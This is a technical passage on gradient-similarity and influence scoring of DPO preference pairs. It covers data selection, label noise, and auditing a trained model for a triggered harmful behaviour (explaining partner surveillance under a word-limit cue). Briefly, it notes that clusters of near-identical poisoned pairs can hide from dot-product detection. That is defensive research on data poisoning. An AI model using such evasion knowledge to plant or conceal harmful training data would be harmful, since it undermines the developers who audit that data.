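Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give another reason to expect lopsided training. They treat the probabilities of the two responses, each divided by its probability under the reference model, as free variables. They show that once the margin is positive, the loss changes faster with the rejected response's ratio than with the chosen one's. But the gradient above gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, so in a real model the outcome also depends on the lengths of $g_w$ and $g_l$ and the angle between them.

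### What a label swap does to the score

Exchanging the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of $g_w - g_l$ and the sign of the margin. The gradient of the swapped pair is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{swap}} = \beta\,\sigma(M)\,(g_w - g_l) = -e^{M}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}$$

because $\sigma(M)/\sigma(-M) = e^{M}$. The direction reverses exactly. The size stays the same only when the margin is 0, as it is for every pair at the start of training. If the model has since learned the pair, the swapped label contradicts what it has learned and pushes harder than the original.

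The table continues the example with $\beta = 0.1$. It keeps $g_w$, $g_l$ and $t$ fixed at both margins, although in a real model they would change during training. The difference $g_w - g_l$ is $(4, 0, 3)$, with length 5, and the target gradient has length 3.

| Pair | Weight | Push on the parameters | Dot product with target | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, margin 0 | 0.050 | (0.20, 0, 0.15) | 0.70 | 0.93 |
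| Swapped, margin 0 | 0.050 | (−0.20, 0, −0.15) | −0.70 | −0.93 |
| Original, margin 2 | 0.012 | (0.05, 0, 0.04) | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Swapped, margin now −2 | 0.088 | (−0.35, 0, −0.26) | −1.23 | −0.93 |

At a margin of 2, the swapped pair's gradient is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as the original's. The cosine has the same absolute value in all four rows.

An auditor can therefore find the cosine for a swapped pair without computing another gradient, even when the score is summed over several checkpoints. A summed dot product needs more care because the pair's margin differs at each checkpoint. Both results describe single steps on the swapped pair, starting from checkpoints trained with the original label. Training with the swapped label from the start would produce different checkpoints, so measuring the swap's full effect requires retraining, which Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2.

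Adam breaks the exact reversal, because its update mixes the new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. For the first parameter in the example, the original pair has a gradient of $-0.20$ at margin 0 and the swapped pair has $+0.20$. If the running average is $-0.10$, the new average, with Adam's usual weights of 0.9 and 0.1, is

$$0.9\times(-0.10)+0.1\times(-0.20)=-0.11$$

for the original pair and

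$$0.9\times(-0.10)+0.1\times 0.20=-0.07$$

for the swapped pair. Adam raises the parameter in both cases. If this happens across many parameters, a pair and its swap can both score positive against the same target. The old average says nothing about either label, so an auditor who wants the score to reverse can leave it out and keep only Adam's scaling of each parameter. The reversal is then exact at margin 0. At other margins it is only approximate, because the scaling also depends on the size of the new gradient.

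### What the cosine discards

The cosine discards the length of a gradient, so it does not reflect the weight of a pair. A pair that the model gets wrong, with a margin of $-4$, has about 55 times the weight of one that it gets right, with a margin of $4$, yet the two can have the same cosine.

At the start of DPO training this does no harm, because every pair has the same weight. The weights diverge as the margins grow. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up $\sigma(-M)$ over training for each of 1,000 pairs. In two versions of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total after one epoch and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. They report a similar shift in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 12% to 42% between the first and second epochs. Such a fast rise is hard to explain if these are running totals, because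 the average weight in the first epoch would have to be below 0.2, although every pair starts at 0.5. The GPT-2 figures are more reliable evidence that later training depends mostly on a minority of difficult pairs.

Ignoring the weight can help when auditing a finished model. Suppose the model learned a behaviour from one pair, which now has a margin of 6, and failed to learn from another, which has a margin of $-1$. The second pair has almost 300 times the weight of the first, so a dot product computed on the finished model would favour it, even though the behaviour came from the first.

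*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where attackers plant training examples to cause a chosen error. A group of similar malicious examples can drive down the loss on all its members, and their small gradients make them look harmless. The paper's solution is to rescale every gradient to length 1, as cosine similarity does. By the same reasoning, a thousand near-identical bad preference pairs could raise one another's margins until a dot product no longer identified any of them.

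A high margin shows that the model learned to satisfy a pair, but it may have learned this from other pairs, and the cosine does not distinguish the two cases. An auditor with saved checkpoints could multiply each cosine by $\sigma(-M)$ at that checkpoint, which would give more weight to the stages of training where the pair still had a strong effect. Margins take little compute because they need no gradients. Applied to the finished model alone, this correction would bring back the bias against learned pairs.

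The Adam version of the score has another problem on late checkpoints. It gives nearly identical updates to examples with very small gradients, so it barely distinguishes between pairs that the model has learned. Plain gradients avoid this problem, and an auditor may have to use them anyway because developers usually release a model without its Adam averages.

### Long responses

LESS corrects for a bias toward short responses, which arises because it averages the loss over a response's tokens. DPO instead sums token log-probabilities, so each extra token adds a term to the gradient. The gradient of a 400-token response would have twice the norm of a 100-token response's gradient if token gradients pointed in independent directions, and four times the norm if they all pointed the same way. A score that uses unnormalised DPO gradients is therefore likely to favour pairs with long responses.

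Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made this point in *SimPO*, which introduced a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. They concluded from the two methods' gradient formulas, and from earlier findings by others, that longer sequences get larger updates under DPO and can dominate training. Removing the division by length from SimPO made one Mistral-7B model's responses 26% longer on a set of test prompts and another's 6% shorter. Both models did worse when judged with a correction for length.

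*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about scoring. It uses gradients of preference pairs to decide which pairs people should label, and it has no target set. In each round, the model generates responses to 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 unlabelled pairs. For each pair, the method computes the difference between the two responses' LoRA gradients and projects it to 8,192 numbers. It then picks 50 pairs whose differences are large in directions that earlier picks did not cover. Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the difference, so the method can score a pair without a preference label.

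The models trained on these pairs generally got higher rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs from two other selection methods. To avoid the cost of human labelling, Lin and colleagues used a reward model to choose the preferred responses. They also used reward models for the evaluation, so the results may partly reflect what reward models score highly.

Lin and colleagues also ran the method with and without scaling every gradient to length 1. Scaling consistently helped Google's small Gemma-2B model on WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers. It made little difference on a summarisation dataset, which they attribute to more uniform response lengths. They give conflicting explanations for the benefit. When describing the method, they cite LESS and warn that unscaled gradients favour short responses, but when discussing the results, they write that these favour long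 ones. The second explanation fits DPO, because the gradients come from summed log-probabilities. The experiment supports scaling for a method that favours large gradients, but it did not test cosine similarity to a target set.

The cosine also leaves in place an effect of length within each pair, because it rescales only after the rejected response's gradient has been subtracted from the chosen one's. If the chosen response is a 400-token answer and the rejected one is a 20-token refusal, the answer will probably dominate the difference, and the cosine will mostly measure how closely that answer resembles the target. An auditor could divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens before subtracting, as SimPO does, but the result would describe a SimPO-style step rather than the step DPO took.

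A model can also learn response length from preference data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the successor to OLMo 2, unfiltered preference data have a length bias, and controlling for length during DPO substantially shortened the model's outputs. If the examples in an auditor's target set are also unusually long, pairs may score high because of their length rather than the behaviour under investigation.

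### Tokens that both responses share

The two responses in a pair often begin with the same words. If their first ten tokens are identical, those tokens have the same log-probabilities in both responses, and their gradients cancel completely in $g_w - g_l$. After the responses diverge, the gradients for a word that appears in both cancel only partly, because the word's probability depends on the text before it. In the worked example, the entry of 8 cancels completely because it is in both gradients. If two gradients each have length 10 and a cosine of 0.95, their difference is only about 3.2 long.

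Yuan and colleagues showed in simplified settings that the dot product of the two responses' gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. This dot product can be large and positive even when the dot products between individual tokens are small and negative. The shared text therefore strongly affects how each response's probability changes but contributes little to the direction of a gradient-similarity score.

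Sasaki and Sato measured how many gradient entries are close to zero in five models. They drew 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and computed gradients for all of each model's parameters before any DPO training. The table compares the DPO gradients with gradients from SFT on the chosen response alone.

| Model | Parameters | Near-zero entries, DPO | Near-zero entries, SFT |
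|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 91% | 4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 95% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 91% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 93% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 92% | 14% |

They attribute the contrast to cancellation, but part of it may come from how they scaled the gradients. They multiplied the DPO gradients by $\beta$ and left the SFT gradients unscaled, and they give neither the value of $\beta$ nor the cutoff for "near zero". Suppose $\beta$ was 0.1, the cutoff was the same for both kinds of gradient, and the entries were normally distributed. Even if the chosen and rejected gradients were unrelated, so that nothing cancelled systematically, 77% to 92% of the DPO entries would count as near zero in the three larger models, compared with 27% to 30% in the GPT-2 models. The evidence for cancellation is therefore much stronger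 for GPT-2 than for the larger models, unless the cutoff accounted for the difference in scale.

Another of their measurements does not depend on scale. For GPT-2, they averaged the DPO gradients of 100 pairs about helpfulness, did the same for pairs about harmlessness, and listed the largest 1% of entries in each average. Between 11% and 19% of all the listed entries were on both lists, compared with 49% to 55% for SFT gradients. At least in these small models, DPO gradients for different kinds of preference are concentrated in more distinct sets of parameters than SFT gradients are.

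Sasaki and Sato did not study projected LoRA gradients, so we can only infer how sparsity affects a LESS-style score. Each entry in the gradient of the LoRA matrix $B$ combines a whole row of the full weight gradient, so a full gradient that is mostly zeros can still give a LoRA gradient with few zeros. The random projection in LESS also mixes every entry into every output, so its error hardly depends on how many entries are zero, and sparsity should do it little harm. Sparsity would be a problem for a method that needs less computation because it keeps only a random sample of the entries, since a few large entries could contain most of the signal and the sample could miss them.

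Sparsity is no reason to use a smaller projection either. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 7% of the entries is still more than 500 million numbers. Lin and colleagues found that projecting their LoRA gradients to fewer than 8,192 numbers made selection worse, and that using more brought no further gain. If unrelated pairs do affect mostly separate parameters, their true cosines with a target will be close to 0, and the projection's error could then determine much of the order in the middle of an auditor's ranking.

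Sasaki and Sato caution that the cancellation may weaken or vanish when the two responses have little text in common. A refusal and a detailed answer usually differ from the first few words. The responses for each prompt in the OLMo 2 data also came from a pool of 20 models, which makes long identical openings less likely. Cancellation may therefore matter least for pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, like those Xiao and Aranguri found in that dataset.

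## Using the scores to select preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the data used to align language models with human preferences is noisy. To avoid the least reliable labels, a developer chooses a target set of trusted pairs, scores every pair in the pool against that set, and uses the scores to choose which pairs to train on.

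### The choices at each step

A developer targeting one behaviour, such as refusing to help people spy on a partner, can write or hand-check a few dozen target pairs. Developers who want a generally better assistant often set aside a random sample of the pool instead. This takes no extra work, but the sample contains the same kinds of labelling errors as the rest of the data.

Random errors in the target labels do less harm than systematic ones. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its DPO gradient, so a fraction $q$ of wrong labels shrinks the average target gradient to about $1-2q$ times its correct length without changing its direction. With 40% of the labels wrong, the gradient is a fifth of its correct length, but it still ranks the pool correctly if the target set is large enough for the errors to cancel. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if labellers favoured long answers, the target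 gradient points toward long answers however many pairs it averages.

The DPO gradient is the natural choice for both sides of the comparison. Cosine similarity stops long responses from dominating the scores, while the dot product preserves each pair's weight. Influence functions better approximate the effect of removing a pair, but they require far more computation.

How many pairs to keep depends on the pool. If the pool is broad and the target narrow, most pairs are irrelevant and it makes sense to keep only the top few percent, as LESS does. If nearly every pair is relevant and some are mislabelled, removing only the lowest-scoring tenth keeps more of the useful data.

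The last step is to train from the original checkpoint with unchanged settings, then compare the result with models trained on the full dataset and on a random subset of the same size. The random subset is needed because DPO overfits easily and a smaller dataset means fewer training steps, so a model may improve only because it trained for less time.

### Removing harmful pairs from reward-model data

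Fein and Aranguiz-Dias pruned the training data of a reward model. They used TL;DR, an OpenAI dataset in which people chose between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they discarded the texts and kept only the roughly 8,500 pairs in which at least one summary had 24 tokens or fewer. Because the reward model, a LoRA version of Llama-3.2-1B, never saw the texts, it could learn about style but hardly about accuracy.

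They computed influence functions for the LoRA weights, about 1.2 million numbers. For each of 100 validation pairs with gradient $g$, they solved

$$(H+\lambda I)\,x=g,\qquad \lambda=0.01$$

and took the dot product of $x$ with each training pair's gradient. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the equation solvable where the loss is flat. Their solver, the conjugate gradient method, improves $x$ step by step and never has to write out the Hessian $H$, because it needs only the product of $H$ with a vector. They estimated each product from 20 randomly drawn training pairs. The method assumes the same $H$ at every step, so drawing new pairs each time adds noise to the solution.

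They averaged each training pair's influence over the 100 validation pairs, removed the pairs that appeared most harmful, and retrained. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random and by plain gradient similarity, which leaves out $H$. Removing 10% of the pairs by influence function raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain they saw, while removing 15% left accuracy about the same as with all the data. The gain over the full dataset was not statistically significant, and with 1,000 test pairs the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about 3 points. Removing pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing them at random.

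The results at the other end of the ranking were much clearer. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, meaning those most aligned with the validation gradient, and the model retrained on the remaining 70% performed at chance. When they instead removed the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful, the retrained model scored about 56%. The model saw only summaries, so the validation gradient may largely have reflected some simple feature of the preferred summaries, such as length or style.

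Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs than for helpful ones. In their view, a helpful pair adds new information, so it moves the parameters in directions where the loss is still fairly flat. If the curvature is similar in all those directions, dividing by it does not change how the helpful pairs rank. A harmful pair contradicts most of the data, so it moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, and the curvature varies from pair to pair. Suppose two pairs both have a dot product of $-4$ with the validation gradient, but the curvature is 8 along one pair's gradient and 0.5 along the other's. Gradient similarity gives them the same score, while the influence function gives them $-0.5$ and $-8$, because the rest of the data would undo most of the first pair's effect.

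They present this as speculation, and another of their results counts against it. If it were right, the two methods should agree about the most helpful pairs and differ about the most harmful ones, but they agreed strongly about the most harmful pairs and barely more than chance about the most helpful. That strong agreement also makes it odd that removing the pairs one method ranked most harmful helped, while doing the same with the other method's ranking did not, unless the difference was mostly noise. So the evidence that gradient similarity finds helpful pairs is fairly good, but the evidence that influence functions are better at finding harmful ones is weak.

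### Why the highest scores can mislead

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a reason to distrust the highest scores as well. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored the training pairs against the average validation gradient. They call this score an influence function, but they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so it is the dot product of DPO gradients. They then split the pairs by score into three equal groups and continued training from that epoch's checkpoint separately on each group.

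Training on the lowest-scoring group made the models worse, raising the test loss and pushing the average test margin below zero. Training on the middle group steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. With the highest-scoring group, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing.

The average loss and the average margin can rise together when a few pairs gain a great deal and many lose a little. Suppose ten test pairs all have a margin of 0.5, so the average loss is 0.47. If two of them move to a margin of 8 and the other eight fall to $-0.5$, the average margin rises to 1.2. The average loss also rises, to 0.78, because once a pair's margin is large, increasing it further barely reduces the loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the top group overfits the model to a narrow set of preferences. They attribute this to the validation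 set, whose labels reflect the tastes of particular annotators and only roughly indicate human preferences in general.

Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only the pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper percentile. They support this with a calculation in which noise in the validation labels makes the extremes of the ranking less reliable. The calculation shows that the error in a pair's score grows with the length of its gradient, so pairs with long gradients will more often land at either extreme by chance. Cosine similarity would remove that effect. The calculation does not show that middle pairs are better than top ones, since a noisy score can still be right on average.

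Part of the middle group's advantage may simply come from pairs the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues note that these pairs score near zero and so fall in the middle group. Further training on them changes the model only slightly, and that alone would keep the test loss steady.

When Nayak and colleagues sorted instruction data by gradient similarity, the most similar group gave the lowest target loss, with no reversal at the top. But they measured that loss on the target examples, so overfitting to the target set would also lower it. Zhang and colleagues used separate test pairs.

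### Why a pair can help one model and hurt another

The gradients of the two responses and the margin all depend on the model, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another. For instance, a pair that contrasts a correct calculation with a wrong one may teach a weak model arithmetic, but a strong model that already gets the calculation right may learn only the chosen response's style, good or bad.

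Zhang and colleagues found that their selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. They also trained several models on the 64% of UltraFeedback pairs whose responses differed most clearly in quality, according to GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, this raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen3-8B-Base at 63.8%. These results show that the value of a set of pairs depends on the model. Showing that a particular pair helped one model and harmed another would require retraining both models with and without it.

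### Two scores that need no gradients

Computing the exact scores for the 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B took almost ten hours on one H100 processor, or more than four seconds per training pair. LESS processed about 1.6 examples a second with a model seven times as large on an older processor, so some of this time is due to how Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients. They propose two substitutes for the exact scores that need less compute.

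LossDiff turns the usual calculation around. Instead of taking a step on the candidate pair $d$ and measuring the loss on the validation set, it trains a copy of the model on the validation set and measures how far the loss on $d$ falls:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d)=\ell(d;\theta)-\ell(d;\theta_{\text{val}})\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(d;\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

The dot product is symmetric. The approximation assumes that $\theta_{\text{val}}$ is one small step away from $\theta$, but the copy trains on thousands of validation pairs. Even so, the correlation between LossDiff and the exact score reached 0.77 on the Qwen model.

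The other substitute, IRM, is the implicit reward margin after a short period of training. Zhang and colleagues find its correlation with the exact score empirically, and a first-order expansion helps to explain it. If training has moved the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, then for small movements

$$M\approx\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

so the margin is itself a gradient-similarity score, with the whole movement of the model so far as its target. Early in training, that movement resembles the validation gradient, and the correlation reached 0.67 on the Llama model. By the fifth epoch it had fallen to 0.06. At that point, pairs with large margins have small gradients, and the approximation is poor.

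LossDiff-IRM keeps a pair only if both scores are in their middle ranges. It needs two forward passes per pair and took five minutes for the 5,000 pairs. After one epoch, about 77% of its selection matched the selection by exact scores. That overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because IRM's selection still overlapped with the exact-score selection by 55% even when IRM's correlation had dropped to 0.06. The performance of the resulting models is a better check, and on Pythia-410M, training on the LossDiff-IRM selection and on the exact-score selection gave similar win rates.

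### How much the selected pairs improved the models

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and another 12,227 for validation. They trained five models with DPO and with SLiC, a related method that stops increasing a pair's margin once it passes a fixed threshold. Other language models judged each trained model's answers against those of its own SFT version, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The table shows the DPO models' average win rates over four benchmarks, and the last column averages the relative gains on the four.

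| Model | Pairs kept | Trained on all pairs | Trained on LossDiff-IRM selection | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77.8% | 86.6% | 8.8 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 6.9 | 11.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 11.0 | 16.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 64.2% | 75.9% | 11.7 | 18.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 12.2 | 17.7% |

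Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement in win rate of 13.58% with 50% to 64% of the data, but their results for both training methods work out at 13.4%, or about 9 percentage points, and the smallest share they kept was 52%. For Qwen3-8B-Base with DPO, they report a gain of 15.14%, but their win rates give 11.2%. They also treat the percentile cut-offs as settings to tune. If they tuned them on the same benchmarks, the true gains are somewhat smaller.

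Training on less data does not explain the improvement, because a random 64% of the pairs gave average win rates of 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, slightly below the full dataset. Filtering with an external reward model worked better than random selection, bringing Qwen3-8B-Base to 66.1%. But the full dataset was a fairly weak baseline, since Qwen3-8B-Base did at least as well when trained on the 12,227 validation pairs alone as on the training set, which is four times larger.

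The discarded pairs provide the best evidence that the scores work. After DPO on these pairs, of which there were about 17,600, Llama-3.1-8B won only 61% to 64% of comparisons on three benchmarks. It won about 73% after training on the validation set, which is smaller and close to a random sample. The discarded pairs were therefore worse than ordinary ones, and a shortage of data does not explain the lower win rates.

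Deliberately flipping 40% of the validation labels lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from the full dataset. This is roughly what one would expect if random flips shorten the target gradient without changing its direction, though Zhang and colleagues call this kind of result surprising.

### Selection by implicit reward gap

An even simpler method is to select pairs by margin alone. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a model that has already had preference training to compute the implicit reward margin of every pair, then keep the pairs with the smallest margins. They recommend keeping 10% to 15%. They tested the method on four datasets, training both reward models and DPO models. They report that keeping 10% of the data this way gave better results than five other selection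 methods, and better results than the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns most from pairs that are difficult for it. Among pairs that the model ranks correctly, those with margins near zero have the largest weight in the DPO gradient. But their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so pairs with strongly negative margins come first, even though Qi and colleagues describe such margins as undesirable. A negative margin can mean that the model has something to learn or that the label is wrong, so on a noisy dataset this rule may preferentially select mislabelled pairs.

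This rule also conflicts with LossDiff-IRM. If the IRM cut-offs remove the top and bottom tenths, LossDiff-IRM discards the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins, which is the tenth that Qi and colleagues would keep. The conflict may arise because the two methods compute margins with different models. Zhang and colleagues use the model being trained, after an epoch on the same pairs, so a pair whose margin is still very low probably contradicts the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues use a separate model, and a low margin may only mean that this model has not learned the material. They also argue that the selected pairs are good for any model, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair's value depends on the model.

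Like ActiveDPO, the margin uses no target set, so it can select for difficulty but not for a particular behaviour. Having a target set also seems to matter for general quality. Zhang and colleagues tried selecting by IRM alone, keeping the middle 80%, and the AlpacaEval win rates of their two 8-billion-parameter models stayed within about a point of the full-data results. Selecting by LossDiff alone raised them by 4 to 6 points. IRM alone helped on the smaller Pythia models.

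### Preference gradients as a target for instruction data

Preference gradients can also guide the choice of ordinary instruction data. *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target gradients in LESS with DPO gradients, because a target task often has no single best answer, only answers that people like more or less.

Guo and colleagues first train a model briefly on 5% of the instruction data, then with DPO on pairs that contrast the original responses with the model's own. For each target prompt, two other models write an answer and GPT-4 scores both. The answer from one particular model is always marked as chosen. If GPT-4 scored that answer higher, the pair represents a desired change; otherwise, it represents a change to avoid. An instruction example scores high if its SFT gradient has a high cosine similarity with the gradients of the pairs that represent desired changes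 and a low one with those of the pairs that represent changes to avoid.

Llama-2-7B trained on 5% of the LESS pool scored 50.8 on MMLU, 56.6 on TyDiQA and 43.1 on BBH, on average about 0.9 points more than with data selected by LESS. This advantage could be chance, because it is barely larger than the gap between two supposedly identical versions of LESS.

Each pair to avoid is a correctly labelled pair with its labels swapped, and the swap only changes the sign of the cosine. Subtracting similarity to the swapped pairs is therefore almost the same as adding similarity to the correct ones, differing only in how strongly each pair counts. Guo and colleagues nevertheless credit much of the method's success to using both the correct and the swapped pairs.

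The method also gives each instruction example its own balance between the two directions, using simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes. With the stated settings, the search makes only about 90 small changes to a list of 52,002 random starting balances, so most of them should stay close to where they started. On 218 test prompts, a small model trained on the resulting selection won 74 comparisons and lost 60 against the same model trained on the full dataset. With a fixed balance, it won 61 and lost 75. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

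### Gradient alignment during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses as it trains, so the gradients from a training problem keep changing. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient similarity to this setting. It uses GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem, has a judge mark them right or wrong, and pushes the model toward answers that did better than the group's average. With only two answers, one right and one wrong, the update is proportional to $g_w-g_l$, the direction of a DPO step on the same two answers.

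Every ten training steps, GradAlign samples new answers to a small set of trusted validation problems and averages the resulting gradients. It does the same for each candidate problem, ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the validation gradient, and trains on the top quarter, or the top 5% in one experiment. Yang and colleagues estimate that this adds about 65% to the computation.

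In one test of GradAlign, coin flips replaced the rewards for half of the problems. Corrupted problems made up 17.8% of GradAlign's first selection, compared with 50% for random selection. They made up 81.8% for a common alternative, choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, because a coin flip also gives a success rate of one half. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 44.4% on two held-out sets of competition mathematics with GradAlign and 37.2% with random selection. Cosine similarity separated clean from corrupted problems better than the dot product did.

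GradAlign did best when the target was narrow. In a pool where 12% of the problems came from the number game Countdown, 92.9% of the problems it first selected were Countdown problems. Accuracy on the game reached 34.0%, against 10.4% with random selection. Using ten validation problems instead of a hundred lowered accuracy only slightly, to 32.7%. On a large collection of problems from the web, where the targets were broader, GradAlign beat random selection by only about two points.

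GradAlign takes candidates from the top of the ranking, which Zhang and colleagues recommend discarding. The two results are compatible because GradAlign uses the cosine and recalculates its scores as the model changes, which leaves less time to overfit to a fixed target direction.

### Single examples in a successful selection

A good selection can still contain many individual errors. In the coin-flip test, more than one in six of the selected problems had meaningless rewards at the start, yet the model learned much more than it did from a random selection. An auditor who treated a low score as proof of a bad reward would have been wrong even more often. Half of the pool was clean and the selection took only a quarter of it, so about 39% of the rejected problems must have been clean.

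Yang and colleagues also scored the same problems twice, with newly sampled answers each time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem and 0.79 with 512. Most of their training experiments used 16 answers per problem. A preference pair has fixed responses, so its score does not have this sampling noise, but it still depends on the checkpoints, the random projection and the choice of target pairs.

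Even a stable ranking may not show which pairs the model needed. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias made one list of the most helpful pairs using gradient similarity and another using influence functions, and the two overlapped little more than random lists would. Yet accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the pairs on either list. Because they removed thousands of pairs at once, the drop in accuracy cannot show which method was right about any single pair on which the two disagreed.

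## Setting up an audit with the same scores

An auditor starts with a trained model, the preference pairs used to train it, and an unwanted behaviour. Suppose the model explains how to read a partner's private messages whenever the user adds a word limit. The auditor has to describe that behaviour as a target set, decide at which point in training to compute gradients, and choose how many pairs to flag.

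### Building the target set

Each member of the target set is a preference pair with the unwanted response marked as chosen and an acceptable one as rejected. A DPO step on such a pair would teach the behaviour, so training pairs whose gradients point in the same direction are suspected of teaching it too.

The prompts should be ones the model handled well before preference training. If the SFT model already gave the harmful answer, the behaviour probably came from an earlier stage, and the preference data may not be the cause. The auditor therefore samples the starting model and the trained model on many candidate prompts and keeps those where only the trained model misbehaves. Detecting rare behaviours takes many samples. If the model misbehaves in 7% of its responses to a prompt, ten samples will miss this almost half the time, while a hundred will miss it less than once in a thousand.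 Few prompts may pass the filter. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 and kept 150.

The audit subtracts the gradient of a refusal from the gradient of a harmful answer. Using the harmful answers' gradients alone, as LESS does with good answers, would be simpler, but much of what a model learns from a single text concerns the text's subject. Suppose a model has three parameters, which affect how much it writes about phones, how readily it complies with harmful requests, and how long its answers are. The log-probability of the harmful answer has gradient (6, 2, 1), and that of a refusal has gradient (5, −2, 0). Both have a large first entry because both texts mention phones and messages. Subtracting the refusal's gradient leaves (1, 4, 1), which is mostly about compliance.

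| Training pair | Gradient difference | Cosine with harmful answer alone | Cosine with harmful answer minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full guide to phone security, preferred to a vague one | (5, 0, 2) | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| A cruel insult, preferred to a refusal | (0, 4, 1) | 0.34 | 0.97 |

The harmless guide ranks first when the target is the harmful answer alone, but switching to the contrast puts the insult first, although it has nothing to do with phones. Real parameters don't separate this cleanly, but in any model the subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common.

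The target also includes every other difference between the unwanted and acceptable responses. If the unwanted responses all come from the trained model and the acceptable ones from the starting model, those differences include everything else that preference training changed. Xiao and Aranguri counted about 6.1 bold markers per response in OLMo 2 after DPO and 1.1 before, so the target could retrieve pairs that teach bold type. An auditor can avoid much of this by taking both responses from the trained model and matching them for length and formatting. The trained model usually still gives the acceptable answer some of the time.

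The target set can be small, but it should resemble the training data. Min and colleagues swapped some labels in a preference dataset to favour long answers, trained a reward model on it, and used influence functions to look for the swapped pairs. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen swapped pair ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.800 when the target pairs came from the same dataset and favoured short, helpful answers. It fell to 0.620 with 145 target pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model. The smaller target set is unlikely to be the reason, because with matching data the AUC levelled off at about 50 target pairs. In a similar test for sycophancy, it levelled off at about 100.

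Some behaviours are easier to recognise than to write down as pairs. An assistant may be faintly condescending, for example, without any one sentence being at fault. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source library for tracing model behaviour to training data, describe a way around this. The auditor samples several responses to a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and a judge model gives each response $y_k$ a score $r_k$ for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The target gradient is then, apart from scaling,

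$$t=\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. As in GradAlign's updates, responses that score above the average count positively and the others negatively. The method depends on the judge, so if the judge finds long answers more condescending, the target will include length.

### Getting the sign right

An auditor could also use a target set of good behaviour and flag the pairs with the lowest scores. This is equivalent to flagging the highest scores against a target set of bad behaviour only if the two target gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They do if one target set consists of the other's pairs with their labels swapped and every pair counts equally in the average. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the underlying point for a single pair, that swapping the labels leaves the DPO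 gradient on the same line. If the target sets have different prompts or responses, their gradients may not be opposite.

Suppose a model has two parameters, one for compliance and one for detail. The unwanted target, (4, 3), represents a preference for a detailed harmful answer over a curt refusal. The good target, (−4, 3), represents a preference for a detailed refusal over a curt harmful answer. The two target vectors and the gradients of three training pairs all have length 5.

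| Training pair | Gradient | Cosine with unwanted target | Cosine with good target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Q | (0, −5) | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| R | (5, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |

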